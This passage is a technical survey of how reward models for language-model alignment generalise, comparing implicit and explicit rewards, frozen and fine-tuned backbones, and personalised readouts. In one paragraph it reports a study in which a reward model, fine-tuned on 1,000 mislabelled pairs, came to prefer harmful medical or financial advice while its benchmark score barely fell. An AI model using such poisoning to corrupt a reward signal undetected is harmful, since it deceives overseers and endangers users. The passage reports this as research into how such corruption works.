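The Persona answers are short and artificial, so Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on UltraFeedback. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, 2,000 training comparisons and three random seeds, which gives 18 matched comparisons per test set. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish, and 39 of 40 paraphrases were valid in a manual check. To test a change of subject, they used mathematics and code from RewardBench and mathematics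 problems from RewardMATH.

The table shows average accuracy. The last column counts a difference of less than one percentage point as a tie.

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit wins / ties / implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 / 3 / 2 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 / 2 / 0 |
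| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 / 0 / 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 / 4 / 7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 / 5 / 13 |

Explicit models did better on responses to the same kind of prompt, but implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues interpret the gap on the original test set as a milder form of the same problem, because new responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

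The table does not show that rewording hurts implicit models more, though. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit models. Translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit models. The gap was already 10.6 points on the original text, so these results would also fit a simpler account in which implicit models learn less from 2,000 comparisons. The test sets are also small. With 200 pairs, one model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the gap between explicit and implicit models in French.

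The two kinds of model differed more sharply after training on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH. Both reached 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on the mathematics problems from RewardBench the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. Razin and colleagues class this shift between datasets as a change of wording only, although problems from another collection may differ in other ways. On code, the implicit models again did better, scoring 74.0% against 60.4% for the explicit models. Neither kind was better than guessing on UltraFeedback.

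One result fits the theory poorly. Implicit models trained on general chat scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics, while those trained on mathematics scored 51.5%. Razin and colleagues do not explain why implicit models sometimes transfer better to a new subject, but they expect factors other than token-level cues to be involved.

They did rule out two other differences between the models as explanations, in experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An implicit reward depends on the hidden states throughout the response, so they trained an explicit model on the average of those states. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they trained an implicit model without that subtraction. The pattern stayed the same both times.

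A third kind of reward model reads the prompt and response, followed by a question such as whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as its reward. This reward comes from the unembedding matrix, as in an implicit model, but the scored token is the same for every response. These models behaved like explicit ones, scoring 71.4% on UltraFeedback and 66.7% on the paraphrases. After training on RewardMATH, they scored 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics. The weakness of implicit models therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens, not from using probabilities as rewards.

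Explicit models also separated responses more widely. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between two responses' scores was 1.01 standard deviations of the rewards for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit models. Earlier work by Razin and colleagues on reward models as teachers showed that wider gaps make policy training easier.

### A bound for DPO after finitely many steps

An implicit model can still generalise to new prompts if the possible answers stay the same. Im and Li (2024) proved a bound for this case in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*. In their example, a model is asked whether it would make a certain statement, and DPO trains it to answer "Yes" if the statement fits a persona, such as a risk-averse one, and "No" otherwise. Their proof, like the earlier analysis of noisy feedback, covers training that stops early.

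With a frozen backbone and one-token answers, the score difference on a new prompt changes at a rate proportional to the average, over the training pairs, of

β² · sigmoid(−rᵢ) · s · (g · gᵢ),

where rᵢ is the current score difference on training pair i, and g and gᵢ are the hidden states of the new prompt and the training prompt. The number s is 2 if the two prompts have the same preferred and rejected answers, −2 if the answers are swapped, and 0 if they share no answer. This has the same form as the update for a linear readout, but it compares the features of prompts instead of responses.

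For example, a cautious training statement at (1, 0) contributes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for a new cautious statement with features (0.9, 0.1). A reckless training statement at (−1, 0) has the opposite preferred answer, so it also contributes (−2) × (−0.9) = 1.8. Both push the model towards the right answer.

To turn this into a guarantee, Im and Li assume that the prompts cover K concepts, such as personality traits or political views. Each concept has a direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Its prompts form two Gaussian clusters, one on each side of a centre that all concepts share. Each cluster has Q training prompts and one fixed pair of answers. Among other conditions, the clusters must be narrow, the shared centre must lie close to the origin, and different concepts must rarely use the same answer tokens.

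Under these assumptions, after a training time proportional to K/β², the model orders every training pair correctly with high probability. Its score differences all lie between 0.027 and 1.10, and the share of new prompts on which it picks the wrong answer is at most

2 K Q² e^(−Q^(1/4)/6).

At a fixed Q, doubling the number of concepts, K, doubles both the training time and the bound. Training slows because each concept supplies only 1/K of the average gradient, and the concepts barely affect one another. The bound grows because the proof adds up the chance of an unlucky draw in each cluster. The bound is only an upper limit, so actual error may not rise with the variety of values.

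The bound is too loose to be informative at realistic sizes. Im and Li's experiments used 450 training statements on each side of a persona. For K = 1 and Q = 450, the formula gives an upper limit of about 188,000 on a share that cannot exceed 1. The limit falls below 50% only at about 6 billion prompts per cluster, or about 8 billion for 16 concepts.

Collecting more data would not help, because the theorem requires the standard deviation of each cluster in every direction to be at most 1/(4√Q), which shrinks as Q grows. For embeddings scaled to a length of about 1, Im and Li measured an average squared distance of 0.227 from the cluster centre. If this variance is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation in each is 0.0074, which allows a Q of at most about 1,100.

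They checked their assumptions on Llama-2-7B and found that, after subtracting the component that all personas share, the directions of different personas were nearly at right angles, as the theorem requires. Before the subtraction, the average cosine similarity between personas was high. They took this as confirmation of a shared component, but the theorem's limit on the size of that component implies a similarity of at most 0.2.

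Im and Li also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. With more personas, score differences on both training and test prompts grew more slowly, and so did accuracy. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B supported the same conclusion. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, the 2025 version of the work, presents the theory as a scaling law in value diversity and sample quantity. But the experiments compare models after the same number of steps, so a model trained on 16 personas sees about a sixteenth as many examples of each as a model trained on one. This difference could explain the entire slowdown, and longer training would offset it, so the experiments don't show that diverse values are harder to learn from the same number of examples per value.

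## Freezing, fine-tuning and constraining the backbone

When Razin and colleagues reworded the answers to their agree-or-disagree questions, a readout fitted to the hidden states of frozen instruction-tuned models still ordered every pair correctly, so fine-tuning could not have improved its accuracy. Ordinary preference data is harder, and how far pretrained features suffice without fine-tuning depends on the data set, the layer the readout uses and the number of comparisons.

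### What a readout finds in frozen features

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, is one of the hard cases. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) fitted small classifiers, called probes, to the hidden states of a frozen model with 2.6 billion parameters. A linear probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network did so 64.9% of the time. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), also using HH-RLHF, reports 66% for a linear reward model and 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If the linear model used embeddings from a newer model, we can learn little about freezing from this comparison.

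In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes that reached 57% to 62% accuracy on HH-RLHF. They treat the rate at which annotators agree with each other, about 63%, as a ceiling, but the ceiling should be higher. If each annotator independently picks the better reply with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 63% when p is 75.5%. A model that always picked the better reply would then match about 75.5% of the labels. Fine-tuned models come closer to that figure. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and reached 72.6%.

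With very few labels, a frozen backbone can give higher accuracy than a fine-tuned one. Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe on Qwen 3 0.6B and to fine-tune a classifier from the same model with LoRA. The probe was more accurate on HH-RLHF (57.7% against 56.5%) and UltraFeedback (62.1% against 57.2%), but much less accurate on Nectar, a set of responses ranked by GPT-4 (75.3% against 85.5%).

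Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with far more data in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained on Unified-Feedback, a large mixture of preference data, with Gemma-2B-it as the backbone. Their frozen model had a small nonlinear network as its head. The prompts and responses in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench differ in kind from the training data.

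| Test data | Frozen, 40,000 pairs | Fine-tuned, 40,000 pairs | Frozen, 400,000 pairs | Fine-tuned, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, held out | 63.9% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| HHH-Alignment | 68.6% | 70.3% | 66.4% | 73.4% |
| MT-Bench | 68.2% | 69.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

Ten times as much data did not improve the frozen model on Unified-Feedback, as the theory of fixed features predicts. Gemma-2B has 2,048 features, so the excess loss from fitting a linear readout, d/(2n), is only 0.026 nats at 40,000 comparisons. The remaining error comes from the features or the form of the head, so more labels cannot remove it. Fine-tuning did benefit from the extra data. It beat the frozen model on Unified-Feedback and, by a smaller margin, on the unfamiliar test sets. HHH-Alignment has only 221 pairs, so its accuracies have a standard error of about 3 points.

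Some of the frozen model's deficit may come from using the wrong layer. Reward models usually take φ from the last layer, which pretraining has shaped for predicting the next token. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, fitted linear readouts to frozen Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text. The best layer was always below the last one, by 4 layers in the 2B model and 12 in the 8B and 32B models. In the 4B model, moving the readout from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy by 5.8 points. They chose the layer on one labelled benchmark, so the gain on that benchmark is probably somewhat inflated.

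The benefit of unfreezing the backbone also depended on the kind of comparison. Li and colleagues generated training pairs automatically by changing one detail in a web caption, such as the colour of a fence. On these pairs, training only a readout on the frozen backbone matched full fine-tuning, but on 15,000 curated preference pairs, unfreezing the backbone raised accuracy by 11 points to 61.3%. A plausible reason is that the backbone already represents whether a caption fits an image, while curated preferences mix several criteria that no single direction in the frozen features captures.

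### How comparisons move the features

The reward is θ · φ, where θ is the readout's weight vector and φ the features. If training could move the hidden states directly, a gradient step would move the winner's features by η · sigmoid(−s) · θ, where η is the learning rate and s the current score difference, and the loser's features by the same amount in the opposite direction. These updates are always parallel to θ. A new readout starts out random, so the earliest updates go in an arbitrary direction.

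A small example shows how this can damage the features. Let the winner have features (1, 0), the loser (0, 1), and the random readout be (−0.6, 0.8). The score difference is −1.4, so the model is confidently wrong. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 improves the readout to about (−0.2, 0.4), but it also moves the winner's features to (0.76, 0.32) and the loser's to (0.24, 0.68). The distance between them falls from 1.41 to 0.63 because the step adjusts the features to fit the bad initial readout.

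Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022, for simple linear networks, that fine-tuning can do worse than freezing the backbone when the pretrained features are good and the test data are far from the training data. Their remedy was to fit the readout first and then fine-tune. Higuchi and colleagues use the opposite order, but their network starts from random directions, so it has no pretrained features to damage.

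Training on comparisons also changes the size of the hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that the norm of the readout stays close to its initial value of 1 throughout training. The Bradley–Terry loss favours ever larger score differences, so these have to come from the hidden states. In their runs with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the winner's and the loser's hidden states grew over the epoch, much more for some pairs than for others. They argue that the resulting spread in hidden-state norms is the main cause of overfitting in reward models.

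The weak point in the argument is that feature norms vary too little to cause large errors in the reward. The reward equals ‖θ‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between the readout and the features. The values of ‖φ‖ that Hong and colleagues plot for Qwen2.5-3B lie between about 174 and 186, a range of some 7%. At a fixed angle, a 7% change in norm changes the reward by 7%, which can only reorder responses whose scores were already close, so larger errors have to come from the angles.

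Their remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the average reward in a training batch. They describe it as a penalty on outliers, but as written it gives no penalty to a batch with rewards of 10 and −10, because their average is zero. The gradient they print belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared rewards, which would be 100 for this batch. The written version mainly fixes the overall level of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined. It is unclear which version produced the results.

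Those results are mixed. Hong and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. The worse answer has the more polished style in the benchmark's "hard" pairs, and the better answer does in its "easy" pairs.

| Strength of the penalty | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
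| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty made the model rely less on style but did not make it more accurate, since ignoring style lowers accuracy whenever style happens to favour the better response. That may still be a good trade-off when training a policy, which can easily learn to produce style. Hong and colleagues also measured how many of the 4,096 directions the hidden states effectively fill. Without the penalty, the figure was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench; with it, both were about 34. Bounds based on effective dimension require this sort of measurement, although they concern differences between hidden states, not the states themselves.

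Fine-tuning can also squeeze the features together. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned a strong open reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was labelled as the better one. Before fine-tuning, the model never preferred the harmful answer in their test pairs, which covered eight areas of advice. Afterwards it preferred the harmful answer in 87.6% of pairs (medical training) or 97.6% (financial training). Its score on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points, so the change would have been hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark.

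Training was free to change the readout, but the readout barely moved and the features changed instead. The angle between the last-token hidden states of sound and harmful answers shrank from 27.6 degrees to 3.5. Puri and Prakash then trained a control model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, and the angle shrank almost as much, to 4 degrees. The control preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5% of pairs, but its average score difference between sound and harmful answers dropped from 37 to 3. This compression alone therefore doesn't reverse the model's preferences. The reversal came from a further rotation, produced only by the harmful labels, that brought harmful answers closer to the readout's direction.

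The contrast with Hong and colleagues probably comes from the different starting models. They began with language models that did not yet produce reward scores, whereas Puri and Prakash began with a reward model whose scores were already very far apart. Puri and Prakash's training also included a small penalty that pulls the average reward towards zero. Both answers in a control pair were sound, so both probably had high scores that the penalty would have pushed down, which may account for part of the compression.

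### Keeping the features close to where they started

If fine-tuning both adds useful features and damages old ones, a developer might allow the features to move but charge for it. Yang and colleagues did this by keeping the language model's original output layer next to the new reward head. Both use the same hidden states, and training minimises

(1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text loss.

The preferred version of the text loss is −log sigmoid(β log π(y+ | x)), which falls as the model gives the winning response a higher probability. The hidden states therefore have to remain useful for producing text. With 40,000 comparisons, adding this loss when fine-tuning the Gemma model raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on Unified-Feedback, from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment and from 69.1% to 73.0% on MT-Bench. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the average RewardBench score rose from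 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 comparisons, but only from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. The gain was larger with less data, as one would expect of a constraint.

It is less clear that preservation explains the gain. The text loss also trains the backbone on the winning responses, which gives it new information about what good answers look like. When Yang and colleagues used the DPO loss as the text loss, with the original model as its reference, HHH-Alignment accuracy at 40,000 comparisons was 71.6%, barely above plain fine-tuning.

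Le and colleagues constrained the features directly. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty of λ times the average squared distance between the trained and original last-layer hidden states over the response tokens. They tested it in a weak-to-strong setting, in which a model with about one billion parameters learned from human labels and then labelled the training data for a model with eight billion. The table shows results for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested on two other helpfulness data sets without further training.

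| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Strong model, plain fine-tuning | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Strong model, early stopping | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
| Strong model, penalty on change in weights | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| Strong model, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model, original labels instead of the teacher's | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

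Every method tested for constraining the model helped, including stopping training earlier. A penalty on weight changes, which *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) also used when training a reward head, did better than ANCHOR on one target and worse on the other. Constraining the model too strongly hurt. When Le and colleagues made λ ten or a hundred times larger, accuracy fell on the source data set and both targets, and the best model was not the one whose features stayed closest to the original.

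To check whether the features themselves had also improved, they froze each trained model and fitted a new readout on HelpSteer3's original labels. ANCHOR's features gave a more accurate readout than the plainly fine-tuned features, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback.

On average across all the experiments, a plainly fine-tuned student fell 6.4 points short of a strong model trained on the unfamiliar data set's own labels. ANCHOR reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points, but even a strong model trained on the source's original labels was 5.2 points short. Most of the loss therefore comes from differences between the data sets in prompts, writing styles and annotators' standards, and keeping the old features cannot make the annotators' standards agree. When Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR reached 56.8% and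 the strong model trained on the original labels reached 58.4%, both below the weak teacher's 59.4%.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, limit the information in the features rather than how far the features move. Their model, InfoRM, compresses the prompt and response into a latent representation, from which it computes the reward. Training maximises the latent representation's mutual information with the label (how many bits of information one gives about the other) minus β times its mutual information with the input. They also analyse an upper bound on the model's generalisation error.

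In Le and colleagues' figures for Anthropic Helpful, the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs. Recording which response is longer takes one bit and gives about 0.02 bits of information about the label, while a one-bit cue that picks the winner 75% of the time gives 0.19 bits. By this rough calculation, such a bottleneck with β at 0.1 drops length and keeps the stronger cue. It would do so whether that cue was factual accuracy or the house style of a model that annotators happened to like. A bound on generalisation error doesn't rule out shortcuts of this kind, because generalisation error, in the usual sense, compares error on the training data with error on new data from the same source, where the house style would still predict the labels.

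### Which features the reward depends on

Researchers can look for such cues with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often describe what each direction responds to. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model from these directions. It compares how often each direction is active for winners and for losers, and keeps the 128 that most favour each side. A small network then turns the hidden state's inner products with these 256 directions into a score.

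With Gemma-2-9B-it as a frozen backbone and 1,000 training pairs per task, SparseRM had the highest accuracy on a truthfulness data set and beat most of the LoRA-tuned reward models on two safety data sets. Its inner products add no information to the hidden state, so the benefit must come from having fewer directions to weigh. For a linear readout trained on 1,000 comparisons, d/(2n) is 1.8 nats with all 3,584 features and 0.13 nats with 256. Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same three data sets, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the chosen directions transfer to others.

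Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked which pairs a reward model gets right only because it was trained on them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 25 different subsets of each of two data sets, PRISM and Community. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on the pair gave to the human choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. They also measured 84 properties of each response and fitted a model to predict the scores from differences in these properties between the paired responses and from information about the users and data sets.

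The models memorised pairs in which the user strongly preferred one answer, though these pairs should need memorising least. In PRISM, the training objective included the user's stated strength of preference, which may have encouraged this. The pattern also appeared in Community, where the objective did not include it. Apart from the strength of preference, the best predictors of memorisation were incidental details of data collection. In PRISM it mattered which of 21 language models had written each response, and in Community it mattered whether the user had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

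On pairs they had not seen, the models relied on simple rules, favouring longer, more complex and more compliant answers. They had to memorise the exceptions. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between winners and losers in PRISM, the winners in pairs with high memorisation scores were typically brief, sometimes a single word. These results are associations, and each pair was outside the training subset only five times, so the scores are noisy. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

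Le and colleagues' figures show that the preferred response is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in their three helpfulness data sets but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in their three harmlessness data sets. A reward model that learned from the helpfulness data to favour longer responses would therefore be wrong more often than right on the harmlessness data.

Freezing the backbone does not stop the readout from learning shortcuts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues for updating only the reward head, partly because earlier work had found that retraining a network's last layer makes it more robust. That work got its best results with retraining data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. In ordinary comparisons the shortcut still predicts the label, and a readout will use any frozen feature that separates winners from losers. When Li and colleagues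 paired each caption with the caption of another image, their frozen readout reached 99% on the training pairs but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model, because it had learned to judge length and style. When they paired human captions with machine-written ones, the readout scored 36% on the benchmark, well below chance. Two readouts trained on different kinds of altered caption had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in how well they detected false statements about an image.

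### Where fine-tuning overtakes a frozen backbone

For the small models in these experiments, fine-tuning seems to overtake frozen features between a few hundred and about 15,000 comparisons. Frozen features won on two of three data sets with 500 labels, but clearly lost with 15,000 curated pairs and with 40,000. The exact point depends on the data, as Nectar and the altered captions show. None of these studies found that frozen features beat fine-tuned ones on unfamiliar test sets, so the reversal that Kumar and colleagues described has not appeared for reward models, though few of the studies looked for it. Fine-tuning's advantage was smaller on unfamiliar data, which suggests that some of what the models learned in fine-tuning was specific to the source of the training data.

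The theory of fixed features predicts one side of this crossover. After about 100,000 comparisons, more labels would barely improve a linear readout over 2,048 features, and only changing the features can improve the model much further. The features may limit accuracy much earlier, and the formula doesn't measure how good they are.

No theorem gives the number of comparisons at which fine-tuning becomes worthwhile. The smoothness-based bounds ignore pretraining and are far too loose. Awano and Suzuki's model comes closest, because its network starts from a pretrained subspace. It needs few samples, which makes it less surprising that 1,000 pairs could redirect a reward model trained on 26 million. But the theory does not measure how much accuracy a model loses on a given data set when ordinary fine-tuning overwrites its other features.

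Some of the lost features may matter to particular groups of people. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries, and grouped its conversations by the users' location and age. Preferred and rejected answers had clearly different average activations in the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 1B, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the version already aligned with mainstream preference data. On standard preference data, alignment had increased the difference. A smaller distance between averages doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a readout could still separate preferred from rejected answers along a direction in which they vary little.

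## One readout per person over shared features

Most of the theory so far assumes that one reward function, plus noise, produced every comparison. But preference data sets pool many people's choices, and developers usually train on them without regard to who chose what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and, when a data set mixes pairs judged for helpfulness with pairs judged for harmlessness, the instruction the annotator received.

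### What one reward learns from people who disagree

In the earlier example of limited attention, the fitted scores followed the Borda count, or average win rate, because all pairs were equally common. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the same holds when people disagree, except that the win rate is averaged over people as well as opponents.

The majority's favourite can lose under this rule. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses without error. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time but always beats C, so it comes first with an average of 70%. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, and the model predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% do. The majority could put A first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would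 cut B's average to 40%. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people this incentive to misreport.

B may be the better compromise here, but in other cases the model favours the answer preferred by a majority that has little at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of them from high-income families. Its developers ask users whether an answer should mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it lowers the reward by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 5 for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = +0.2. If each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of the first group and 99% of the second choose the answer that mentions the grant, or 41% overall. The reward model fits this figure exactly by scoring that answer 0.35 below the one that omits the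 grant.

A population in which everyone mildly preferred to leave the grant out, by 0.35, would produce the same votes. The average effect would then be −0.35 instead of +0.2, so anonymous single votes can't determine even its sign. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even when people choose without error, no method can always recover the order of average rewards from such data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the fitted reward as that of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's votes.

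Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, and computed the share of the variation in reward that the responses themselves explain. With one version of the model, this share was 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on its harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on the two combined, so the hidden difference in instructions could be detected from the drop. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving one. Using another version of the model and ranking responses by a very low quantile of their score distributions reduced this to 13%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points.

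The estimated spread depends on the assumed form of the distributions, including the assumption that the scores of two responses vary independently. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proved that, without annotator information, no estimator that minimises an average loss over the data can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between users.

### Common features, personal weights

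If the data set records which annotator made each choice, a reward model can treat people differently. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give person h the reward

r_h(x, y) = θ_h · φ(x, y),

where everyone shares the features φ and each person has their own readout θ_h. In training, they fit the backbone and the readouts of all the raters together, and each comparison passes through the readout of the rater who made it. For a new person, they freeze φ and fit only θ_h, which is ordinary logistic regression with a few dozen weights. The number of features d has to stay small, because with too many the model could become a separate reward model for each rater.

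*PerSPL* (2026) uses a similar design with a frozen backbone. It learns a small set of shared reward directions and then fits only a short weight vector for each new user.

Personal rewards can help most when people disagree firmly. If 51% of users always prefer one answer and 49% always prefer the other, a single reward can satisfy at most 51% of them, while correct personal rewards would satisfy them all.

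### Many raters or many comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues bound how far the average loss on the training data can be from the average loss over the whole population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random, each judge n pairs, and the loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1/(3m)) × ( g + √( g² + 18gm (V_w/n + V_b) ) ), where g = log(2/δ).

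V_w is the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and V_b is the variance between raters' average losses. When m is large, the bound is close to √(2g (V_w/(mn) + V_b/m)). The V_w term shrinks as the total number of comparisons, mn, grows, but the V_b term shrinks only as the number of raters, m, grows.

The table spends 10,000 comparisons in four ways, with V_w = 0.05, V_b = 0.01 and 95% confidence.

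| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited comparisons from each would lower the bound only from 0.043 to 0.042. Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed budget, it is best to collect one comparison from each of as many raters as possible.

That advice applies to estimating the loss of a given model. For a model chosen by training, the bound doubles and log(2/δ) grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models in the class. Their only fully general limit on that logarithm is proportional to the number of users times prompts times pairs of responses, a product larger than any data set. For logistic regression over fixed embeddings, they proved a usable bound whose leading terms fall as 1/√m and don't depend on n.

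The advice also leaves out the comparisons needed to fit each personal readout. When Barreto and colleagues apply the theory to their own model, they treat this fitting as a step inside the model that uses extra comparisons from each person. If each rater gave only one comparison, every rater label would occur once, and the data would be no more informative than anonymous data. A few more comparisons per rater might not help. With at most d comparisons per rater, almost any d features let each rater's readout reproduce all of that rater's choices, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the features are good. Penalties on the readouts weaken this argument because they stop each readout from fitting every choice. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) analyses the same trade-off for classification tasks that share a linear representation, where each task corresponds to a person.

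Real data sets are often this sparse. *CoPL* (2025) tests reward models on simulated users who give only 8 or 16 comparisons each.

### Recovering the average reward

A developer may want the option with the highest average reward, such as the answer that mentions the grant, instead of a model for each person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person must judge the same pair before that option can be identified. They rank language models, but the same argument applies to responses.

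If a person chooses an option with probability p, the reward difference is the log-odds of p, which equals the infinite sum of (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k over k = 1, 2, 3, …. From R independent answers, we can estimate the first R terms without bias, and the terms left out shrink exponentially with R. With R = 1, only the win rate is left, which gives the Borda count again. Aiyer and Shao proved that on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats are necessary and sufficient, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward between two options. A simpler method, which estimates each person's reward difference within fixed limits and averages the results, needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

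The constants depend on the scale of the rewards and can be large. In the grant example, the expected value of the truncated sum, averaged over users, has the right sign only with 39 or more repeats, because the strong preference of the 20% is hard to measure from a few answers. The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a person who remembers their first answer will probably give it again. Aiyer and Shao report that an early Chatbot Arena data set had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all pairs.

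### Which raters the features need

Raters need to differ in what they care about, however many there are. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a learner that chooses responses using its current estimates and updates those estimates after each choice. Kang proved that the learner's total regret stays bounded if the users' readouts together cover every direction of the features that could change someone's best response. Otherwise, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. It is sufficient for the readouts to span the whole feature space, which requires at least as many different users as features. The proof assumes that each user's best response beats the next best by a fixed margin.

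The condition also matters for people who were not in the training data. If no rater cares whether an answer cites sources, the loss does not favour a feature for citations, so a readout over φ may be unable to express the preference of a later user who does care.

Sharing features should help small groups most. If each group has its own full readout, Zhu and colleagues' lemma applies to each group separately, with n equal to the number of that group's comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) instead learns one matrix of shared directions from everyone's data and a short weight vector for each group. The paper proves that the resulting confidence bound shrinks with the size of the whole data set. Only the shared matrix can pool data in this way, since each group's weights must still be learned from its own comparisons. In a test on film reviews, where the majority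 liked positive reviews and the minority liked concise ones, the earlier method with separate reward models needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups reached rough parity.

### Tests on simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on UltraFeedback with simulated people. Each person liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs, and always chose according to these preferences. The model, built on Gemma 1.1 2B, was not given these properties and learned its own features. In the main setting, they trained it on 60 people and then fitted readouts for 500 others. A single reward model that ignored differences between people predicted the 500 people's choices with 62.6% accuracy.

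| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy with a personal readout over 32 features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five or fewer comparisons from a new person, a personal readout did worse than the single reward model, but with ten or more it did clearly better. Accuracy also rose with the number of training raters, as the theory predicts.

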